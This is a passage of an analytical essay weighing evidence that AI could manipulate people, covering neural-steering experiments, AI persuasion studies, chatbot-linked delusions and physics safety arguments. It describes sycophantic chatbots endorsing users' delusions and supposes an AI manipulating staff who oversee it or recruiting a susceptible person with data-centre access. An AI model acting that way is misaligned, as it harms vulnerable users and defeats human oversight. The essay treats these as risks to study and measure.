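Researchers have also designed stimuli to change brain activity directly. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a model of the visual system to create obviously artificial images that made chosen neurons in monkeys fire more strongly than natural photographs did.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to control neural activity in three macaques by subtly changing ordinary photographs. They recorded from electrodes in a part of the brain that helps the animals recognize objects. On the first day, they measured how about ten recording sites responded to thousands of photographs. Overnight, they fitted a model to those responses and used it to alter new photographs. On the second day, they tested whether the altered photographs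 changed activity at the chosen sites without disturbing the others.

On average, the pictures shifted activity in the intended direction by about two-thirds of its normal range, and the unintended shift was less than half as large. One site produced between 54 and 294 electrical spikes per second for the original photographs, but an average of 514 for the altered ones, even though the researchers could barely see the alterations.

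Of these experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the strong claim. A specialist who compared the two pictures without a model would have had little reason to expect such a large difference in brain activity. But the team did not test whether the monkeys perceived or did anything differently. The rest of the brain may ignore the change, because many patterns of activity may correspond to the same experience. Gaziv and colleagues also speculate that the change might affect areas involved in emotion or decision-making without interfering with vision. They recorded from only about ten sites in a region with some 10 million neurons.

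In language, too, the stimuli that drive the brain most strongly have understandable features. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned people's brains while they read 1,000 sentences, and trained a model to predict the response to each one. They then used the model to find new sentences that would strongly excite or suppress the brain's language areas, and the sentences had those effects in people whose brain data hadn't been used to train the model. Much of the response could be explained by how surprising and how well-formed a sentence was. It makes sense that an odd sentence takes more work to read. The experiment doesn't show that the sentences changed what anyone believed or did.

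### Steering choices with rewards

A sequence of events can influence people even if each event is ordinary. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a network to imitate people playing simple games. They then trained a second program to manipulate that network, and let the second program play against real people.

In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes received a reward. A program tried to steer them towards one of the squares, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but could decide when. It assigned the target's rewards when the player was likely to choose the target, and the other square's rewards when the player was likely to miss them. The 157 players chose the target 70 per cent of the time.

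The second game was a test of self-control. People saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for common ones and hold back for rare ones. The program set the order in advance, without seeing anyone's responses. People made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third was an investment game with ten rounds. A person could hand over some money, which the experimenters tripled, and the program determined how much to return. A version designed to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first and kept more later. Another version, designed to equalize earnings, made the outcome fairer.

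A confidence trickster would recognize these tactics, and Dezfouli and colleagues could explain how they worked after examining them. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) replaces the kind of opaque network that Dezfouli's team used with one with only four internal units, so that researchers can chart how rewards push its choices. The paper also proposes a way to detect when a company's reward system is covertly steering its users. If four units are enough to capture the steering, it probably exploits simple habits of learning rather than an obscure feature of the brain.

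### What limits the search

Critics of the strong claim can point out that designers of adversarial images normally have complete access to the network they are attacking, so they can calculate exactly how each pixel affects its answer. Nobody can do that for a living brain. Without a good model of the brain, an attacker would have to learn from people's responses, which are noisy.

The amount of noise determines how many responses the search would need. Suppose people choose between two pictures, and an alteration moves their choices a fraction *δ* above 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual standard of significance, an experimenter needs roughly

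*n* ≈ 2/*δ*²

answers. A 20-point bias takes about 50 answers, and a 2-point bias takes about 5,000. If somebody tested each of the 150,528 numbers in a small image separately, with 5,000 answers for each at one answer per second, a single person would need about 24 years. A million people could supply the same answers in less than a quarter of an hour. Even this is optimistic, because changing one number would have a far smaller effect than 2 percentage points.

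Pooling answers from a million people also works only for weaknesses they share. The 1997 flashes harmed a small minority, and Gaziv and colleagues had to fit their model to each monkey's own neurons. They also simulated a nearly ideal case in which the artificial "monkey" was made from the same network as the model. Even with data from a collection the size of ImageNet (more than a million images), the alterations were only a fifth as precise as the model predicted. An AI targeting one person might therefore need a lot of data about that person, and would do better if it could watch them respond.

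The best reply to the critics is that today's experiments use weak optimizers. In Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's experiment, image changes generated with an ordinary network rarely disrupted people's judgments, while changes of the same size generated with a robustified network disrupted about 90 per cent of them. Anyone who had relied on the ordinary network would have wrongly concluded that people were immune to such changes. Even the better networks are still poor models of human vision, so a superintelligence with an accurate model might find much more.

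That is a good reason not to treat today's small effects as an upper limit, but it doesn't show that a better optimizer would find a new kind of effect. So far, the alterations that changed people's answers most did so by making one animal look more like another. A stronger optimizer might only get better at this, in which case it could do little more with a picture of a dog than make everyone see a cat.

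### Recognizing a new mechanism

To test whether a stimulus used an unknown mechanism, researchers could show it to specialists beforehand and ask them to write down what it would do. If the stimulus then had a strong effect on new people under ordinary conditions, and the specialists still couldn't explain the effect from known facts, it would be a good candidate for an unknown mechanism. A large effect alone would not be enough, nor would surprising the people who made the stimulus, since the *Pokémon* broadcast surprised its makers through a known mechanism.

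If a future network made 95 per cent of viewers mistake a dog for a cat by adding a cat's ears and whiskers to the picture, this would be a stronger version of a known effect. A nearly invisible change to a landscape photograph that reliably made people trust a stranger with more money would be a different kind of effect. Before attributing it to an unknown mechanism, researchers would need to rule out brightness, flicker and anything recognizable in the picture, and check that equally large changes without the same pattern had no such effect.

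Gaziv and colleagues propose a more practical test: measuring whether changes in neural activity like those in the monkey experiments alter perception and behaviour. If nearly invisible alterations to a picture changed an animal's choices in ways unrelated to what it saw there, that would be evidence for the strong claim. If models of the brain kept improving and the most effective stimuli still worked only through recognizable features or familiar reflexes, the claim would become less likely.

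## Whether persuasion has a ceiling

People who worry that an AI could talk anyone into anything, with no need for altered images or well-timed rewards, usually combine three claims:

1. AI persuades better than the best humans.
2. AI can get most people to act against their own interests.
3. AI can do this by means that nobody understands.

An AI could beat every champion debater and still move opinions by only a few points. Even a large effect on people wouldn't show that the AI had found an unknown psychological mechanism, since swindlers take people's savings with tricks that the police have known for a century.

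Specialists can also misjudge how well a familiar method will work. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's first obedience experiment, in the early 1960s, an experimenter told 40 volunteers to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Milgram described the procedure to psychiatrists, who expected about one person in a thousand to continue to the highest voltage. Twenty-six of the 40 did. Some may have guessed that the shocks were fake, but that could hardly explain the whole gap. The psychiatrists already knew that people obey authority, but they underestimated how far people would go. An AI might likewise use a familiar method more effectively than specialists expect, without discovering anything new about the mind.

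### Two predictions from 2025

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that persuasion has a ceiling. They think machines can far outdo people at only a few real-world tasks, such as chess, where human limitations like slow calculation matter a lot. In many other tasks, chance causes unavoidable errors, and they believe people already perform close to the limit this sets.

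For example, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or "persuading people to act against their own self-interest", particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They admit that the predictions aren't yet precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

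That allowance could matter a great deal, because a program can talk to someone every evening for a year without getting bored. If such patience doesn't count as outperforming people, the prediction is harder to refute but less reassuring.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, treats both predictions as falsified or soon to be. The case is stronger for forecasting. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. Hundreds of entrants had forecast events such as whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Seven months earlier, Metaculus (2026), the platform that runs the contest, had said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI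 might overtake them by mid-2027.

The win shows that AI can compete with good forecasters. It doesn't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because the questions went well beyond geopolitics and the AIs didn't face teams of trained people with tools. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems roughly level with superforecasters, the best human forecasters, on its own questions. But we would also expect a tie if people were already near the limit and AI had just reached it. A clear AI lead over several years would be much stronger evidence against the prediction.

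Such a lead may well be possible. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, so ordinary forecasters were not near the limit. Chaos presumably sets a limit on forecasting, but nobody knows where it lies for politics.

The AIs use familiar methods. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes how Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The program can do in half an hour work that would take the author a week.

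Success at these contests also doesn't show that an AI could steer events, because to do that it would need to know what its actions would cause. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AIs were still worse than top superforecasters on such questions.

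### Debate champions and a one-pound bonus

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled persuaders. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

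Fifty-six of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

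| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use the AI's average result over the first three experiments. Within the same experiment, the AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. The team estimated that the debaters improved by only about one point, which could have been chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking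 to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

This is strong evidence for the first claim, at least for text conversations between strangers. Debaters and canvassers may do better face to face, and in these experiments they couldn't paste in prepared answers. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test negotiators, experienced salespeople, or friends whom the listener already trusted.

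Most of the effect also wore off. When the team contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the team could not distinguish from zero.

In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. About four and a half months later, everyone who returned got another £1 to share or keep, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

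So AI can change what people do as well as what they say they believe. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed a similar test, in which people could donate a £20 bonus to charity, and objected that people often give to charity voluntarily. A small gift to help children is hardly against the donor's interests, so the donation experiment doesn't test their prediction about persuasion.

A full test would be unethical, because it would mean talking people into something that seriously harmed them. Researchers could run a milder test by giving participants £50 and having AIs and professional salespeople try to sell them a bet that loses money on average. If the AIs sold far more of these bets than the salespeople, that would cast serious doubt on the prediction.

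### What made the AI persuasive

Much of the AI's lead came from speed. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The AI also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 such claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

An earlier and larger set of experiments points the same way. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which the journal *Science* published that December, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain. The conversations covered 707 political issues. The team measured how much various changes to the models added to their effect on opinion:

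| Change | Extra effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| A second program to pick the most persuasive replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |

The last result is surprising if you expect an AI to succeed by finding each person's hidden weaknesses. But the models had only a little information about each person, such as their age, party and reasons for their opinion. An AI that had read someone's private messages for years might do better.

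Presenting facts was the most effective of the eight strategies the team told the models to use, ahead of storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. Persuading people with facts is a familiar method, and anyone who had read the AI's messages beforehand could have understood why they might work.

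Some of the gains are harder to explain. To build the second program, the team trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, this model chose the best of at least 12 possible replies. With open models, this added 2.32 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points. This calculation is rough, because the 0.3 comes from comparing different strategies, but it suggests that most of the gain came from something other than extra facts.

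The program presumably picked better arguments or clearer wording. Researchers could check this as they would for pictures, by asking specialists to predict which replies would work. So far there is no reason to think the program found a method that nobody understands.

The more persuasive models were often less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it used other strategies. The team estimated that a model combining the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 in the experiments. Nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

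The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from lying. When the team told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccuracy didn't put people off either. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

Reading speed limits how many facts an AI can give people. It takes more than a minute to read 294 words, so an AI that wrote a thousand times faster would be no more persuasive unless it also chose its words better. Persuasiveness may also increase only slowly with model size. If the pattern in the 2025 experiments continued, a thousand times as much computing power would add less than five points.

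People also seldom discuss politics with a chatbot for 14 minutes unless someone pays them. Views about well-known candidates may be harder to change. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

But these limits apply to one method, in one or a few short conversations. A superintelligence might use a different one, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of many conversations add up. For evidence about long relationships with chatbots, we have to look at people who started using them for their own reasons.

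### Delusions and long conversations

Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described people who developed delusions while using chatbots heavily. This is popularly called "AI psychosis", though *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that most cases involve delusions without hallucinations or the other usual symptoms of psychosis. If the chatbots caused the delusions, they changed people's beliefs far more than any of the experiments did.

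Such cases appear to be rare. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at an American medical centre since December 2022. They found 28 whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use, or about one in 7,700. The true number is probably higher, because a case appears in the records only if somebody mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down.

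OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 per cent of its users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that would be 630,000 people. But about one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so a service that large would have many users with psychosis even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Bergson and colleagues say their figure converges with OpenAI's. We can learn little from the comparison, because their figure counts patients whose notes link their illness to a chatbot, while OpenAI's counts users whose messages look worrying.

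Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of taking psychiatric medication, although 17 were having their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Half the patients were under 28, and about two-thirds were men.

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group had collected from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone they knew. They found clear signs of delusions in 102. In nearly half of these, the person believed the AI was conscious, and in about half, the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. About a third of all the reports mentioned an earlier mental illness, but only 6 per cent mentioned earlier psychosis. Among the reports that included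 the length of chatbot use, the typical length was a year.

These reports can't show how common such delusions are, because people chose whether to send them in. They also can't show what caused the delusions. Someone becoming psychotic may sleep badly, avoid friends and talk to a chatbot all night, so heavy chatbot use could be a symptom. There may also be other causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose mania was brought on by drugs, and whose chatbot then supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

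The timing gives some reason to suspect that chatbots contributed to the harm. In the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o too eager to agree with and flatter users. But more people were also using chatbots by then. Companies could test the connection better by comparing users who received an update early with similar users who received it later. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the research, concludes that current evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

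Even if they do, the mechanism is probably not new. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that chatbots affect vulnerable people by agreeing with them and making things up. In 2023, before most of the known cases, the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard suggested that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, as *The Parallel Consultation* notes.

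The reports are more relevant to the second claim. A third mention a relationship breaking down and a sixth mention a lost job, so some people apparently acted against their own interests after long conversations with a chatbot. However, these people are a small minority, and there is no sign that anyone was steering them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of 19 users' conversations, about half the users had developed pseudoscientific theories on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. Encouraging whatever someone already half believes is much easier than making them believe something chosen in advance.

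An AI might not need to persuade most people, though. Suppose one person in 10,000 (an invented figure) would do something seriously harmful to themselves or others after months of conversation. An AI with 100 million users could find about 10,000 such people. If it instead needed help from one of the 20 people with access to a particular data centre, the chance that any of them was susceptible would be about 0.2 per cent. A low average effect is therefore more reassuring when an AI needs a particular person's help than when anyone's help would do.

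### How companies treat manipulation

AI companies have disagreed about whether persuasion is among the most serious risks. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, listed persuasion as a risk to track. Its highest risk level was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interests, which is close to the second claim. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would address the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigns and looking for covert influence operations.

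Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. That year, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but none for persuasion.

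Rules against political campaigning can stop some customers from misusing a model, but they would do little to stop a model from manipulating people, such as the staff meant to check it, for its own ends. A threshold based on a model's effects could cover both if the company applied it to the model's own behaviour as well as to misuse. It would work without anyone understanding how the model persuades people. But the company would need to measure those effects before the model did any harm, and the published experiments have mostly measured policy opinions and gifts of less than a pound.

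## How untested catastrophes have been ruled out

A company that wants to know how much harm an AI could do can't find out by letting the AI do it. Physicists have faced the same problem at least twice, when they had to decide whether an experiment might destroy the world. In the 1940s they concluded that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere, and in the 2000s they concluded that a particle collider could not make a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

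### Igniting the atmosphere

Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested to other physicists planning the American atomic bomb that an explosion might heat the air enough to start this fusion. The energy released could then heat the neighbouring air until it fused too, spreading the reaction round the planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, who ran part of the project, as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

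The physicists had satisfied themselves before the first test, in July 1945, that this would not happen. The main written account is a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished a year later. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy. On average, each nitrogen nucleus would gain energy at a rate of

gain = ½ *N*⟨*σv*⟩*Q*

where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume, *v* is the speed at which two of them meet, *σ* is the target area that one presents to the other, and *Q* is the energy from each fusion. The angle brackets mean an average over all collisions, and the half is there because two nuclei share the energy. The loss comes from electrons. The hot nuclei heat the electrons around them, and fast electrons give off X-rays whenever a nucleus deflects them. Air lets most of these X-rays escape.

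Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made the worst-case assumption that any two nuclei that touched would fuse. This made *σ* about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. They set *Q* at 17.7 million electronvolts, at the dangerous end of its range. At a temperature of 10 million electronvolts (about 116 billion degrees), each nucleus would gain about 1.3 million electronvolts every millionth of a second. Even so, energy losses just above that temperature were about 1.6 times the gains, and the margin was wider at lower temperatures.

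No bomb could have come near the conditions to which the safety factor of 1.6 applies, so the danger to the planet was smaller than that thin margin suggests. The temperature is several hundred times that inside a hydrogen bomb. The hot region would also have to be about 57 metres in radius, because the fast particles from each fusion would escape a smaller one before heating much of it. Heating that much air would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, while the Hiroshima bomb fissioned less than a kilogram. In a still larger fireball, X-rays would collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off extra energy. The three physicists calculated that this would stop the reaction within a few hundred metres.

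Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had good reason not to rely on a best guess about how readily nitrogen fuses. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) recounts that measurements at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 showed deuterium fusing with tritium about a hundred times as readily as with itself, far more than the physicists had expected. For nitrogen, the three assumed that every pair of nuclei that touched would fuse, which left little room for the true rate to be higher than the one they used.

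"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, still left open a "distant probability" that "some other less simple mode of burning may maintain itself in the atmosphere". It said that even a fire that went out after a few hundred metres might spread enough radioactive material to cause a worldwide catastrophe. It called for more work because its argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, remembered the result as much firmer. In a 1991 interview, quoted by undefined314 on Physics Forums, he said Konopinski had shown that igniting the atmosphere was "incredibly impossible".

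No natural event could have shown the people deciding about the first nuclear bomb whether it would ignite the atmosphere. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released far more energy than any bomb, but it never made the air nearly hot enough to test this. Since 1945, several countries have set off about 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, the largest about 50 megatons, and none has ignited it. Those explosions are good evidence about bombs up to that size, but they weren't available when the decision about the first one had to be made.

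### Stars in place of the collider

The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider could compare it with natural events. According to some theories, space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances, in which case the collider might produce microscopic black holes. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked whether one of these could consume the Earth. They gave several arguments in sequence, each meant to hold even if the one before it failed.

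They began with the standard view that such a black hole would vanish almost at once. Stephen Hawking showed in 1974 that black holes should radiate away their mass, and one this small would last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. A general rule of quantum mechanics supports the same conclusion independently of his calculation: a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it, and no known law would protect a black hole made from ordinary particles.

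Suppose that is wrong and the black holes are stable. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, should then have been making them for billions of years. When a particle of energy *E* hits a stationary proton of mass *m*, the energy available to make something new is about

√(2*Emc*²)

When a cosmic ray of 10¹⁷ electronvolts hits a stationary proton, the collision energy matches the Large Hadron Collider's design energy of 14 trillion electronvolts. Physicists have detected cosmic rays with a thousand times more energy than this cosmic ray.

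But the Earth's survival doesn't prove that the collider is safe. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving at nearly the speed of light and might fly straight through the planet. The collider's two beams meet head-on, so it could make one slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Giddings and Mangano found that this difference in speed matters less if the black hole has an electric charge, as most would when they formed. Electric forces would slow it down, and if it was too heavy for the Earth to stop, the Sun, which has survived for 4.6 billion years, would stop it.

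A neutral black hole could pass through the Sun as well, so Giddings and Mangano turned to much denser stars. A white dwarf packs roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth, and a neutron star packs it into one about 20 kilometres across. Either could stop a black hole that the Sun could not. They then calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow, assuming the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a star:

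| Dimensions of space and time | Least time to consume the Earth | Effect on dense stars |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Short in the worst case | White dwarfs as heavy as the Sun would last only a few thousand years |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | Much the same as with 5 |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | The black hole would consume a white dwarf within about 80 million years |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | The black hole would consume a neutron star within about 10 million years |

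The Sun has about five billion years left, so the last two rows describe no practical danger to the Earth. The Earth could be in danger in the first two rows, but then the white dwarfs that astronomers see, several of which are more than a billion years old, could not exist.

Giddings and Mangano also had to check that cosmic rays reach these stars, because magnetic fields deflect many of them. They chose white dwarfs with weak fields. All neutron stars have strong fields, so they considered those with a companion star. Cosmic rays that hit the companion would make neutral black holes, which could reach the neutron star despite its magnetic field. Even if the black holes were as heavy as the collider could make and only a tenth of the cosmic rays were protons, a typical neutron star with a companion should have received about ten black holes in a billion years.

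The arguments strengthen each other. Black holes could endanger the Earth only if quantum theory were wrong about how they decay but right about how they lose their charge, because the Sun would have stopped charged ones and it has survived. Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which both are true.

A more powerful collider would need a new check. For a proposed collider with about seven times the energy of the present one, the matching cosmic rays need about fifty times as much energy and are thousands of times rarer. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, applied the same test to the proposed collider and ruled out stable charged black holes.

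### What went wrong at Castle Bravo

Exaggerating every known danger, as these physicists did, does not protect against a process that nobody thought to include. The usual example is Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says the laboratory's scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15.

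Most accounts attribute the error to the lithium in the fuel. About 40 per cent of it was lithium-6, which makes tritium when it absorbs a neutron, and tritium fuses easily. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers reportedly treated as inert, although a fast neutron can split it into helium and tritium and leave a free neutron. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as an example of experts who understood the theory but left a reaction out of their model. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about attempts to stop the collider, says the same mistake caused a later bomb, Castle Romeo, to yield 11 megatons, three times the prediction.

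This story may be wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say that failing to account for lithium-7 does not explain the extra yield. Physicists were already studying how both kinds of lithium react with fast neutrons. A paper published on the day of the test estimated how often lithium-7 would make tritium, but its figure was about a seventh of the modern one and covered only one of the ways this can happen.

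The yield was not a complete surprise either. *Castle Bravo: Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that eleven days before the test, the bomb's designers told its scientific leaders to allow for up to 15 megatons in their safety planning. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had kept aircraft far enough away to be safe from an even larger explosion.

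Yet people were still hurt, and the reason is a better example of a missed mechanism. Most of the radioactive debris rose into the stratosphere. The physics of falling dust was already known, but the forecasters underestimated how much would fall back out. Within hours, debris was falling on inhabited islands. About 665 islanders received too much radiation, and a member of a Japanese fishing crew died. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that the fallout would have reached the islands even if the bomb had performed as predicted. The planners had allowed for a bigger explosion, but that margin could not make up for a forecast that mostly left out the stratosphere.

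### When the safety argument is flawed

Giddings and Mangano did not quantify the danger from black holes, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The physics may well justify that figure, but nobody should be that confident in the conclusion, because people make mistakes far more often than once in 10⁴⁰ attempts.

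Ord and colleagues express this with a formula. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if its own reasoning is right. Suppose that it is one in a billion, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the argument, and that there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if there were a flaw. The total is

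10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The correction matters only when the reported risk is tiny. If a report puts the risk at 10 per cent, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw hardly changes it.

An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, because its model leaves something out, or because somebody makes a slip in the calculation. Ord and colleagues count Kelvin's age of the Earth as a failure of theory, though the main fault was in his model. They collected several estimates of how often people get things wrong:

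| What was checked | How often it was wrong |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, by actual retractions | 0.006 per cent |
| Biomedical papers, if every journal had as much scrutiny as the best | 0.1 to 1 per cent |
| Drug doses in hospitals | 1 to 2 per cent |
| Statistical results in samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | 11 per cent |
| Spreadsheets in ordinary use | About 88 per cent |

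They also describe a real safety argument that turned out to have a flaw. Before the American collider RHIC opened in 2000, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, over a million times the calculated risk.

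RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this kind of reasoning. The physicists had treated the survival of the Earth as evidence of safety, but if such disasters destroyed most planets, anyone left to ask would still be living on a lucky one. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to get round this. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, and the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year. (White dwarfs don't have this problem as evidence about black holes, because people would be here whether or not a distant white dwarf had survived.)

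The weak point of the formula is P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it should be, and the answer depends heavily on it. With the other numbers in the example unchanged:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
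| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the experiment dangerous, and many flawed arguments still reach a true conclusion, as the one about RHIC apparently did. The probability that an argument is flawed and the probability of catastrophe if it is both depend on what counts as a flaw, so they have to be estimated using the same definition. Flaws are common but almost never matter if every rounding error counts, and they are much rarer but matter more if only mistakes that remove the grounds for thinking the experiment safe count. Retraction rates and spreadsheet audits include both kinds of mistake, so they are a poor guide to either probability.

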